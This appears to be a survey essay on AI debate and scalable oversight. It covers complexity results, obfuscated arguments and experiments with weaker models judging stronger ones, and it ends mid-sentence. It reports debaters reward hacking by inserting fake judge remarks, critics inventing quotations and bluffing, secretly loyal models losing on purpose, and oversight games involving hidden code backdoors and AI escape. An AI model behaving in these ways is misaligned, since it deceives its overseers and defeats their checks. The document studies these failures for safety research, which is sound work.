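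The same trick works on the judge's own procedure. Alice can write out every step that a polynomial-time judge would take, and Bob can point to one mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that for every question in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length *n*. (The exact class, PSPACE/poly, also allows the judge a fixed table of advice for each length.) If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, and letting the judge make random choices barely lowers this minimum. For a question a million bits long, the minimum is about 20 bits, and the upper bound is 43 if the original judge's procedure takes *n*² steps.

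These figures exclude the debaters' work. In the example with 2⁴⁰ steps, Alice performs the whole computation and produces a list of about 137 gigabytes. If she falsifies one gate and works out everything after it correctly, only one entry in 10¹² breaks the rules. To find it, Bob can check the entries one by one, or run the computation himself and look for the first difference, and either method may take about 10¹² steps. In the terms used for the secret surveillance order, the checking cost *C* has fallen to 43 bits, but the search cost *S* remains and falls on Bob. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited compute, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of limited compute as an open problem.

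### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out a trillion steps takes a lot of work, and researchers hoped that strong debaters could skip most of them. Alice would support her answer with a few large claims, Bob would pick a false one, Alice would support that with smaller claims, and so on until they reached a claim that the judge could settle. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on tests of such debates with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often win with an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument split into so many plausible steps that no one can find the wrong one with reasonable effort, even though both debaters may know that the conclusion is false.

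Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number that nobody has factored. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. Bob can run a quick test which shows that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal any factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. One of these ten claims must be false. If Bob could reliably tell which, he could factor the number, so he has to guess. Alice then divides the range he picked into ten smaller ones. After ten rounds, the chance that Bob has picked the false claim every time is about one in ten billion, and the remaining range is still far too large for the judge to check. Alice doesn't know the factors either. Lying takes her almost no effort, but to refute the lie Bob would have to factor the number, which is far beyond his ability.

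Barnes and Christiano don't think this lie would succeed, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is hard and that his failure to find a factor proves nothing. They worried more about their debates on physics puzzles, such as one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string, where the dishonest debaters had a general method. They chose a claim that would probably be true if their answer was right and had about a 50% chance of being true if it was wrong, argued that it implied their answer, and did the same with many other claims. If the answer was wrong, some of the claims were almost certainly false, but nobody knew which ones.

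The honest arguments looked much the same. When Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of two of them, each already had around 30 claims. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and all of them must be correct. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the whole argument has about a 90% chance of being correct. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, this falls to 37%. Alice says the chance of error per step is 0.1%, and Bob says it is 1%. The judge can inspect a few steps but will probably find no errors whoever is right, which makes their dispute hard to judge.

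A ministry accused of secret surveillance could defend itself in the same way. Suppose the politician under surveillance has found a listening device, so everyone knows that somebody gave an order. The ministry claims that the order is not in box 1 of its archive, nor in box 2, and so on up to box 1,000. If the order is in the archive, one of these claims is false, but the politician doesn't know which.

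Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited compute, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that someone could verify with that debater's resources. The class of problems that debate can decide then shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is like NP except that the checker may make random choices.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring one debater, Alice, to write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other debater, Bob, points to one step, and the judge asks a person about only that step.

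If the full argument has *T* steps, the honest side needs at most on the order of *T* log *T* steps of computation, even if the dishonest side has unlimited compute. Unlimited compute doesn't help a dishonest Alice because every step is in writing, and Bob can find a wrong one by going through the list. If Bob is dishonest, he has to object to a correct step, and the judge will see that it is correct. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with *T*.

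People don't always agree, so the protocol also allows for judgments that vary. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a clear methodological flaw. She must estimate how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If Bob disputes this, the judge puts the question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The number of people the judge must ask doesn't depend on *T*, but it does depend on *K*, which measures how far small changes in human opinion can shift the final answer. With *K* = 1, the formula in the paper gives about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, though constants in such proofs are often far larger than needed in practice.

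### When human judgment is a black box

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, objects that methods from interactive proof theory require mathematically precise questions. The theorem IP = PSPACE doesn't carry over to computations that consult human judgment as a *black box*, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can write down.

The sum-check protocol relies on polynomials, which have a value even when *x* = 57 and so is neither true nor false. This method doesn't work for judging whether a study is sound, because nobody can make that judgment if the statement "this study had a control group" has the value 57.

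Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the theorems for a single prover fail in this setting, so they use two competing provers. Cross-examination doesn't need algebra. If the disputed step is a human judgment, the judge asks a human. An argument can therefore include vague steps, such as judging whether the surveillance of a politician was disproportionate. The protocol leaves that question vague and treats the answer the judge would give as the truth, so Alice and Bob are debating what that answer would be.

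Nayebi also objects that this solution requires human judgment to be correct and unbiased, and that it leaves out computations with no reasonably short transcript for a person to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both as open problems. They also note that their debaters must predict human judgments very accurately, which real AI systems may not be able to do.

The length of the transcript is a serious limitation. An AI system may reach a conclusion in a million steps that only another AI system can follow. If a version that people can follow needs the square of that number, it has 10¹² steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post that explains the protocol, considers an obvious way to shorten the transcript. Alice writes out only the million AI steps, Bob picks one, and Alice expands it into a million human steps, which makes two million in all. But the problem of obfuscated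 arguments then returns, because Alice can fill the short version with claims that neither debater can check, and Bob may know that one of them is false without knowing which to pick.

### Prover-estimator debate

In a newer protocol, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol in 2025, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected version.

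1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how probable it is that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim. If Bob's new estimates don't fit his previous one, Alice gains points, provided that she named the direction of his error correctly.
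5. A human judges the last subclaim. Alice gains points if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she named.

In the RSA-2048 example, Bob says that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the number isn't prime. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so she will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. After the next split, it is off by one point. Alice gains very little, and Bob never has to find the factor.

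This protection against false arguments also makes some true ones hard to defend. Suppose Alice is honest and her argument has 100 true steps, all of them necessary. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one step is false and give each a 1% chance of being the false one. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can't gain much by attacking any of them, but together they imply that her conclusion is certainly false.

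The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires her argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The chain of 100 necessary steps has ρ = 100. Now suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. A quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is only 4.

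(An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* raises a separate difficulty with the 2025 version, which relied on independent pieces of evidence although nobody could verify that they were independent. The corrected definition limits only how often each subclaim is wrong and allows the errors to be correlated in any way.)

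Without stability, an honest Alice can lose even when she is right and knows the answer to every subclaim. An honest Bob can still defeat false arguments on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a loss of usefulness rather than safety.

Stability is much harder to achieve for denials than for accusations. A charge that requires all three of a signature, a date in a register and a missing warrant has ρ = 3. The claim that none of ten million files contains an unlawful order has ρ = 10 million, because any one of them could overturn it. Unless someone finds a better way to support that claim, an innocent ministry could not expect to clear itself by this method.

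*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a simpler procedure in which Alice says which of her subclaims are true. If Bob shows that her argument is more sensitive to errors than an agreed limit allows, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he can calculate from her figures.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support her conclusion, and marks 66 as supporting it. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are marked wrongly. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a wrong mark. If Alice had marked only 50 papers, one wrong mark could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can reject this kind of argument as too sensitive to a single error.

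If the debate goes through *d* levels of subclaims, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024, and about 3,000 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching the lie. With 99 subclaims at each level, the full argument would contain about 9.5 billion claims at the lowest level. The guarantee applies to each question, whereas prover-estimator debate protects the judge only on average over many questions.

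Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box. Finding a false subclaim takes on the order of ρᵈ queries, even with the best way of breaking up the question. For ten million unrelated files, that is again about ten million queries, so somebody still has to go through the archive even with a debate.

### Who supplies the honest opponent

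All these protocols reduce the judge's work by relying on an honest opponent. According to Irving and colleagues, the debaters must be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice may tell lies that Bob can't refute. They therefore use the same trained model for both. A company that wants to train an honest model can easily do that, but if the company or its government is the accused, it has no reason to supply a good opponent. A court might demand a copy of the accused's model to play Bob. But if the model is secretly loyal to the accused, the copy may lose on purpose, and tests may not reveal this loyalty.

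The court would probably prefer an independent opponent, which is likely to be weaker. How much weaker it may be depends on the protocol.

The PSPACE theorem assumes optimal play on both sides, so it does not allow for a weak debater. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob can have a thousandth or a millionth of the accused's compute, as long as he can run on the order of *T* log *T* steps and can tell how people would judge each one. For *T* = 10¹², that is about 4 × 10¹³ steps, ignoring constant factors. If he can check only a tenth of the transcript, he has about a 10% chance of finding a single false step. The court should therefore refuse any argument too long for its own debater to check, just as Christiano's customer can refuse a pile of sand that is too hard to measure. The accused then loses if its only honest justification is too long to check.

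Prover-estimator debate is much less suitable for a weak outsider. The Bob in the theorem needs more compute than Alice and can consult her strategy at every step of his calculation. The bound on his work contains the factor *q*·2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is about 1,500 for three subclaims and about ten billion for ten. The proof also shows only that such a Bob exists. Nobody can run the procedure that constructs him, because it needs access to the true answers, so in practice a developer would have to train him and hope that training finds a good strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of oversight should put learning at their centre.

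The protocol of Li and colleagues is the most favourable to a poorly equipped opponent. Bob doesn't have to know which subclaim is false, or even understand the subject well, because he picks at random and a human judge settles the last claim. Instead of a capable Bob, the protocol needs many debates, about 3,000 in the example with five levels. It works only if the argument is not too sensitive and the judge is right about the claims at the lowest level.

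The accused also has to take part, by writing out its argument or breaking it into subclaims, and Bob needs access to the same evidence. When the evidence is too large for the judge to read, Irving and colleagues let the debaters read all of it and show the judge small parts, but the debaters must not be able to forge those parts. Irving and colleagues also point out that debating whether a coin landed on heads is useless if nobody reveals the coin.

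Even a debate with the right verdict gives a strong debater some influence. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can often choose among several accurate ways to win, and can use that choice to affect what the judge learns about other matters. In their model, the effect of a small bias in each round can build up over many rounds without changing the verdict. A ministry could honestly win a debate about one surveillance order and still steer the court's view of other orders.

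The need for a capable opponent is older than AI. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York State laws that gave him enormous power through a few key phrases. The legislators who voted for the laws had the full text but didn't realise what those phrases meant. They would have needed what the post calls an "anti-Robert Moses", someone with equal legal skill who read the drafts to find those phrases.

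## Experiments in which weaker models judge stronger ones

The theorems about debate assume that debaters play optimally or nearly so. To find out what real models do, researchers give a strong model a question whose answer they know, have it argue before a weaker judge, and count how often the judge reaches the right answer. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from only one adviser. A court is in the same position as that judge when a ministry explains its own archive and nobody can contradict it.

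### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe mixed early results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In 2022, short debates between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023, debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when the AI model GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported clear gains with AI debaters when the debaters could read the passage and the judge could not. The same year, a team led by Zachary Kenton had weak models judge strong ones in mathematics, coding and logic, mostly on tasks with no text hidden from the judge, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

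*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage on QuALITY also shrank when the judge could read the passage. Part of the gain therefore seems to have come from retrieving evidence, since a debater who quotes the decisive sentence saves the judge from having to find it. The judge had less searching to do, but checking may have taken about as much work as before.

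A court that can't read ten million files would benefit from such a debater. But the experiments gave the passage to both sides, and a ministry has no reason to share its archive. If only the ministry's model can read the files, the politician's model has nothing to quote, and the court is effectively left with consultancy. An order opening the archive to the politician's side could help the court more than any improvement in how the two sides argue.

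### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Elasky and colleagues hid nothing from the judge, which saw both the problem and the proposed answer. A critic could therefore help only by improving the check. They used 976 programming problems, for which test cases decide whether a program is correct, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from examples and produce the right grid of coloured squares. Each debate went as follows:

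1. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution.
2. A second copy of the same model, the critic, decides whether it agrees.
3. Both argue for their own view over two rounds, without seeing what the other is writing in the same round.
4. A weaker model, the judge, declares the solution correct or incorrect.

The comparison condition used the same procedure without the critic. Neither side had to defend an answer it considered wrong. Some older experiments had forced the single adviser to do so, which made consultancy look worse than it is.

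If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time, so counting right verdicts would overstate how good it is. Elasky and colleagues instead used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. On this measure, the same judge would score only 41 out of 100. The table shows how many points debate added compared with consultancy.

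| Task | Proposer and critic | Solves alone | Judge | Solves alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | 60.5% | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |

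The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two changes could easily be due to chance. The size of the gains depends partly on how the judge's instructions are worded. With simpler instructions, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 because consultancy did better.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. A lone adviser made the judge more likely to approve a solution, correct or not. A critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails. Such an input is a certificate, because the judge only had to test what the critic had found.

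### When a critic helps

The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. It is the experimental version of the idea that checking is easier than doing. Elasky and colleagues found this gap in all five pairs. The strong models solved between 60% and 74% of the problems alone, but scored between 76% and 91% as verifiers. Two of the pairs had the gap but gained nothing from debate.

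Two conditions distinguished the pairs in which debate helped from those in which it didn't. The first was that the critic had to classify solutions more accurately than the judge did when the judge saw only the problem and the solution. In the two pairs without gains, critic and judge were about equally accurate, so the critic had no advantage from which the judge could benefit. The difference in problem-solving ability is a poor predictor of this advantage. Qwen3.5-122B solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge and gpt-oss-120B solved 8.7 more than its own, but debate helped only the Qwen pair.

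The judge also had to check what the critic said instead of summarising it. Suppose a critic tells a court that file 4,817,233 contains a surveillance order no judge approved. The court can check this by opening the file and looking for a warrant. If it only summarises, it will note that the ministry considers the surveillance lawful and the critic disagrees, then side with whoever sounds more credible. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked through the solution themselves. In the three successful pairs, the judges did so at least 78% of the time. But some judges checked less when they had a critic. gpt-oss-20B worked through the solution in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only in 16% to 31% with one.

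The experiment had only five pairs, and the same two failed both conditions, so it can't show which condition matters more. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. Still, both conditions are plausible, and one can test for them before relying on a critic.

In the successful pairs, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. A judge that checks its critic's claims can become about as good as the critic, but it also misses the errors that the critic misses. The critics mostly erred by failing to object to a wrong solution. If a court's critic misses an order phrased as telephone maintenance, the court will probably miss it too.

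One critique was enough to get nearly all of the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the opening statements, the judges in the successful pairs still reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, judges given two independent advisers instead of one still did worse than judges given a debate, so the benefit came from the criticism rather than the extra computation. People with small budgets might therefore manage with one good expert report instead of a long exchange.

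Elasky and colleagues always used copies of the same model as proposer and critic, so they didn't test a critic that was weaker than the proposer. A newspaper that criticises a ministry's claims will usually have a weaker model than the ministry's. The results suggest that such a critic can still help if it is stronger than the judge.

### Training debaters to win

Kenton and colleagues trained their models to win, whereas Elasky and colleagues used theirs without further training. Training models to win can bring out weaknesses in a judge that ordinary use never reveals. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems similar to those in a well-known American competition. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote solutions, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the final answer was right. In these runs, they used the correct answers only for measurement.

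They first trained Alice alone and rewarded her when the judge approved. Eventually her accuracy fell while her rewards kept rising, a failure known as *reward hacking*. She had learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or a critic. She did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by the 60% mark. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

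This should concern any court that relies on a publicly available model, because an actor with plenty of compute can get a copy, test arguments on it in private and keep the ones that work. The checker in Freivalds' test avoids a similar problem by keeping the random column secret until the product is fixed. A court might likewise have to choose its judge model only after the ministry has filed its case.

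Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, Bob, played by the same model and rewarded with whatever Alice lost. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him and 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues rewarded her for the true answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the first and last figures. They consider it more important that her accuracy with Bob then stayed near its peak, because somebody who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

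To see what a very weak judge would gain, they switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. It could then hardly solve the problems itself. With a single critique from Bob, its verdicts were much less robust than the normal judge's. Letting Alice reply to the critique recovered most of what training had lost, and her accuracy nearly matched what it had been with the normal judge and one critique. In early runs, the normal judge had not benefited from this extra round.

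The extra round did not stop the judge's agreement with the truth from declining. Agreement started lower and fell at about the same rate as the normal judge's had with one critique. The extra round did not make the debaters more honest either. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and Alice answered with capital letters and accusations. The judge did at least seem to pay more attention to the mathematics.

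Elasky and colleagues had found replies useless, and a likely reason for the difference is the critic's incentive. Their critic could agree with the proposer and was not trained to win. Bob gained only when the judge turned against Alice, so he learned to bluff, and Alice could expose the bluff only by replying. An exchange of arguments may therefore be worthwhile mainly when the critic has an incentive to mislead.

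Some of the other results are less favourable to a weak judge:

- Without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also left him little room to explain a subtle error.
- When Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for classifying solutions correctly himself, he learned to do it well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he made slow progress. A finder who has spotted the flaw may still fail to get a weak checker to accept it.
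- In preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside Alice worked no better than having no critic. A court's own critic would usually be in that position, because the ministry trains its model elsewhere.

Kenton and colleagues also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), accuracy rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. So training debaters against each other doesn't reliably protect the judge.

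None of these debaters needed to conceal anything. In one version, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode the instruction. They think this happened because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They call the instruction a relatively mild test and leave models that have learned to mislead for later work. A ministry's model that has to conceal an unlawful order can't win by answering honestly, because the honest answer loses the case.

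### Oversight as the gap in ability grows

A judge slightly weaker than the debaters may do well and a much weaker one badly. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse. They call the overseer the Guard and the model that tries to defeat oversight the Houdini, and had language models of different strengths play both roles in four games:

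- In *Mafia*, one Houdini hides among five villagers, who discuss whom to suspect and vote to eliminate someone each day.
- In *Debate*, two Houdinis defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the Guard picks a winner.
- In *Backdoor Code*, the Houdini hides a malfunction in a program that still passes its normal tests, and the Guard reads the program and decides whether it is suspicious.
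- In *Wargames*, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides whether the escape succeeded.

They rated the players on the *Elo* scale, which comes from chess. If the Guard has rating *G* and the Houdini has rating *H*, the Guard's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

If the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. Its chance falls to 24% if it is 200 points behind and 9% if it is 400 points behind. Each model has separate ratings for playing the Guard and the Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

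The benefit of general ability varied by game. In the main Debate experiment, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, because stronger Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they disguised it better.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest model were 400 points above the first trusted Guard in general ability. They assumed *nested* oversight, in which the Guard checks a somewhat stronger model, which then becomes the Guard for a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so four steps with a 90% chance each have a 66% chance together. With the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates were lower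 for larger gaps.

Debate's 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. Debate's much higher figure therefore doesn't show that it is the best method of oversight. Mafia and Backdoor Code are closer to exposing a hidden abuse, because no critic tells the Guard where to look, so the Guard has to do both the finding and the checking.

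The exact percentages are not very reliable because they depend on straight lines fitted to games between models from 2025 and earlier. The Houdinis were only following instructions to deceive, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The overall trend is more believable, and it is unfavourable to a public whose models fall further behind the actor's.

Engels and colleagues also consider repeated attempts by the strong side. If oversight fails with probability *p* each time and a single failure is permanent, the chance of staying in control through *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With *p* = 1%, this falls to one half after 69 attempts. The formula is the same as for random sampling. Repeated unlawful orders tend to expose an official, but repetition helps an actor who needs only one irreversible success and loses little by failing.

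### Choosing between research proposals

Researchers need a known answer to measure whether a judge was right. Programs, puzzles and mathematics problems have one, but many disputes about power do not. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how models judge without a mechanical check by asking them to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four researchers, who read it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the same researcher had been strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart.

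They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60% of them at its highest reasoning effort setting, but only 48% at its lowest. None of the other models was clearly better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

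Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed the probabilities the models gave by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions advised against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals both answered the same question.

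The researchers' own judgments were also inconsistent. Before any discussion, they agreed with other researchers only 53% of the time across all levels of confidence. The 77% applies to confident choices made after a discussion, which the models did not have. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better, so agreement doesn't show that a judgment was right.

One way to check proposed experiments mechanically is to run them. In *TasteVal* (2026), the model under test only describes experiments, a separate coding model runs them, and a program scores the result. A human expert can make good progress on each task within 40 hours of compute on a single high-end GPU. This method produces a definite score, but checking loses its advantage over doing, because judging a proposal requires doing the work.

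Models may even be worse at such judgments than at producing something to judge. *rTaste* (2026) had AI agents propose inexpensive experiments based on a new paper, then predict the outcomes and choose among their own proposals. The agents were worse at judging their proposals than at making them. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, all the strong models were better at verifying solutions than at finding them.

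The charge that surveillance was disproportionate is more like a research proposal than a computer program, because a court can't rerun events to see what would have happened without the surveillance. Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic could break such a question into smaller claims that a judge can check, but they haven't tested this. Nobody has a list of correct verdicts on these charges, so a court that used debate to decide them couldn't measure whether its verdicts were improving or it was only becoming more confident in them.

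## Measured costs of checking answers and factual claims

Experiments with weak judges mostly measure how often a judge is right. A citizen or a court also has to pay for each check, and whether a check costs less than the work behind the answer depends on the kind of claim. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three forms of the generation-verification gap:

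- The *factual* gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. A model may fail to name a country's capital but correctly accept or reject a city that a user proposes.
- The *computational* gap is the difference between finding a solution and checking one, as in factoring. Davidson and colleagues call finding provably harder for many problems. This goes too far for problems in NP, since the P versus NP question is still open.
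- The *aesthetic* gap is the difference between producing good work and recognising it. Many people can tell that a play is brilliant without being able to write one, but nobody can measure objectively whether they are right.

Most accusations against an official fit none of the three. A checker can't tell from memory or calculation whether the official signed a surveillance order, so they have to look for evidence.

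### Recalling facts and recognising them

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight small open models on paraphrases of them. The models consistently learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly.

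Davidson and colleagues then replaced some answers with new ones. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but confirmed both the old and new answers when asked about each separately. Similarly, a model that has read a ministry's statement and its later correction may confirm both.

Large commercial models are also better at checking answers than at producing them. GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score for about half of a set of basketball games from around 2013. When Davidson and colleagues proposed scores to it, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Suppose one person proposes the true score and another a false one. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the true score in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of cases, only the false one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest. These figures exaggerate the advantage of checking, because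 random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces a correct score.

The size of the gap depends on how much people have written about a fact. The models did well at both tasks for share prices from recent years and badly at both for old lottery numbers. A model can neither recall nor recognise a secret order, because the order isn't in any training data. Even for public facts, more reasoning effort did not close the gap. Smaller versions of the same models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones, so people who can only afford small models are less able to catch false claims.

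### Checking a solution in 193 tokens

Davidson and colleagues measured accuracy but not cost. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured cost on self-contained problems by counting tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The study took 181 mathematics problems that a typical model in it solved 70% to 80% of the time. On these problems, it compared two ways of using GPT-4o, the only one of its 15 models that was not open-source.

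When GPT-4o solved the problems itself, it was right 95.2% of the time and used 483 tokens per problem. When a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the solutions and GPT-4o only checked them, 95.4% of the solutions GPT-4o accepted were right, and GPT-4o used 193 tokens per problem. The accuracy was practically the same, with 60% fewer of GPT-4o's more expensive tokens.

This count of 193 tokens leaves out the 551 that Qwen3-4B wrote for each solution, though these cost little because the model is so small. It also can't include what GPT-4o read, since the solution alone was longer than 193 tokens. With the solution included, GPT-4o processed about 744 tokens per check, more than the 483 it used to solve the problem. Reading a token usually costs less than writing one. If it costs a fifth as much, a check costs as much as writing 303 tokens, and the saving falls from 60% to 37%.

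Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time without any check, so using GPT-4o raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points.

The result also depends on which model wrote the solution. In a separate comparison, on mathematics problems that every model had got wrong at least once, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models' solutions often contradict themselves, while strong models tend to carry an early mistake through consistently. Errors are therefore harder to catch when the public checks a stronger actor's claims.

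Zhou and colleagues also found that the checking models often solved the problem again and compared the answers. On hard problems, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct one. A checker that solves the problem again no longer saves work, and its verdict depends on whether its own solution is right.

### Long checks, cheap scores and majority votes

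Computation used for checking could instead be used for more attempts. A common method is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with two kinds of check on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, counting all the computation involved.

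Writing 32 solutions to a problem took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations on average. Checking all 32 once with a model that reasoned at length about each solution took another 3.1 × 10¹⁶, over 50% more than writing them. A small scoring model, which reads a finished solution and returns a single number, used 4.1 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 2% of the number used for writing.

Taking the most frequent of the 32 answers gave 66.6% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for a single attempt. Taking the highest-scoring answer gave only 60.8%, because a large set of solutions often includes a wrong one with a very high score. Combining votes and scores gave 69.1%. Montgomery and colleagues found such combinations more accurate than reasoned checks below about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem. Above that level, extra attempts added little and reasoned checks did better. They also cite a study by Singhi and colleagues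 in which reasoned checks needed up to eight times as much computation as plain voting to match its accuracy.

None of this helps if every attempt is wrong. Voting also can't establish whether an official gave a secret order, because asking a model 32 times only produces 32 guesses if it has no access to the archived records.

Combining many weak checkers is another way to reduce the resources that checking requires. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined 33 models and gave more weight to the more accurate ones. They estimated each model's accuracy mainly from how often the models agreed, and used very few known correct answers.

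A simplified case shows why this is possible. Suppose half of all solutions are correct, and two checkers are each right with probability *a*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

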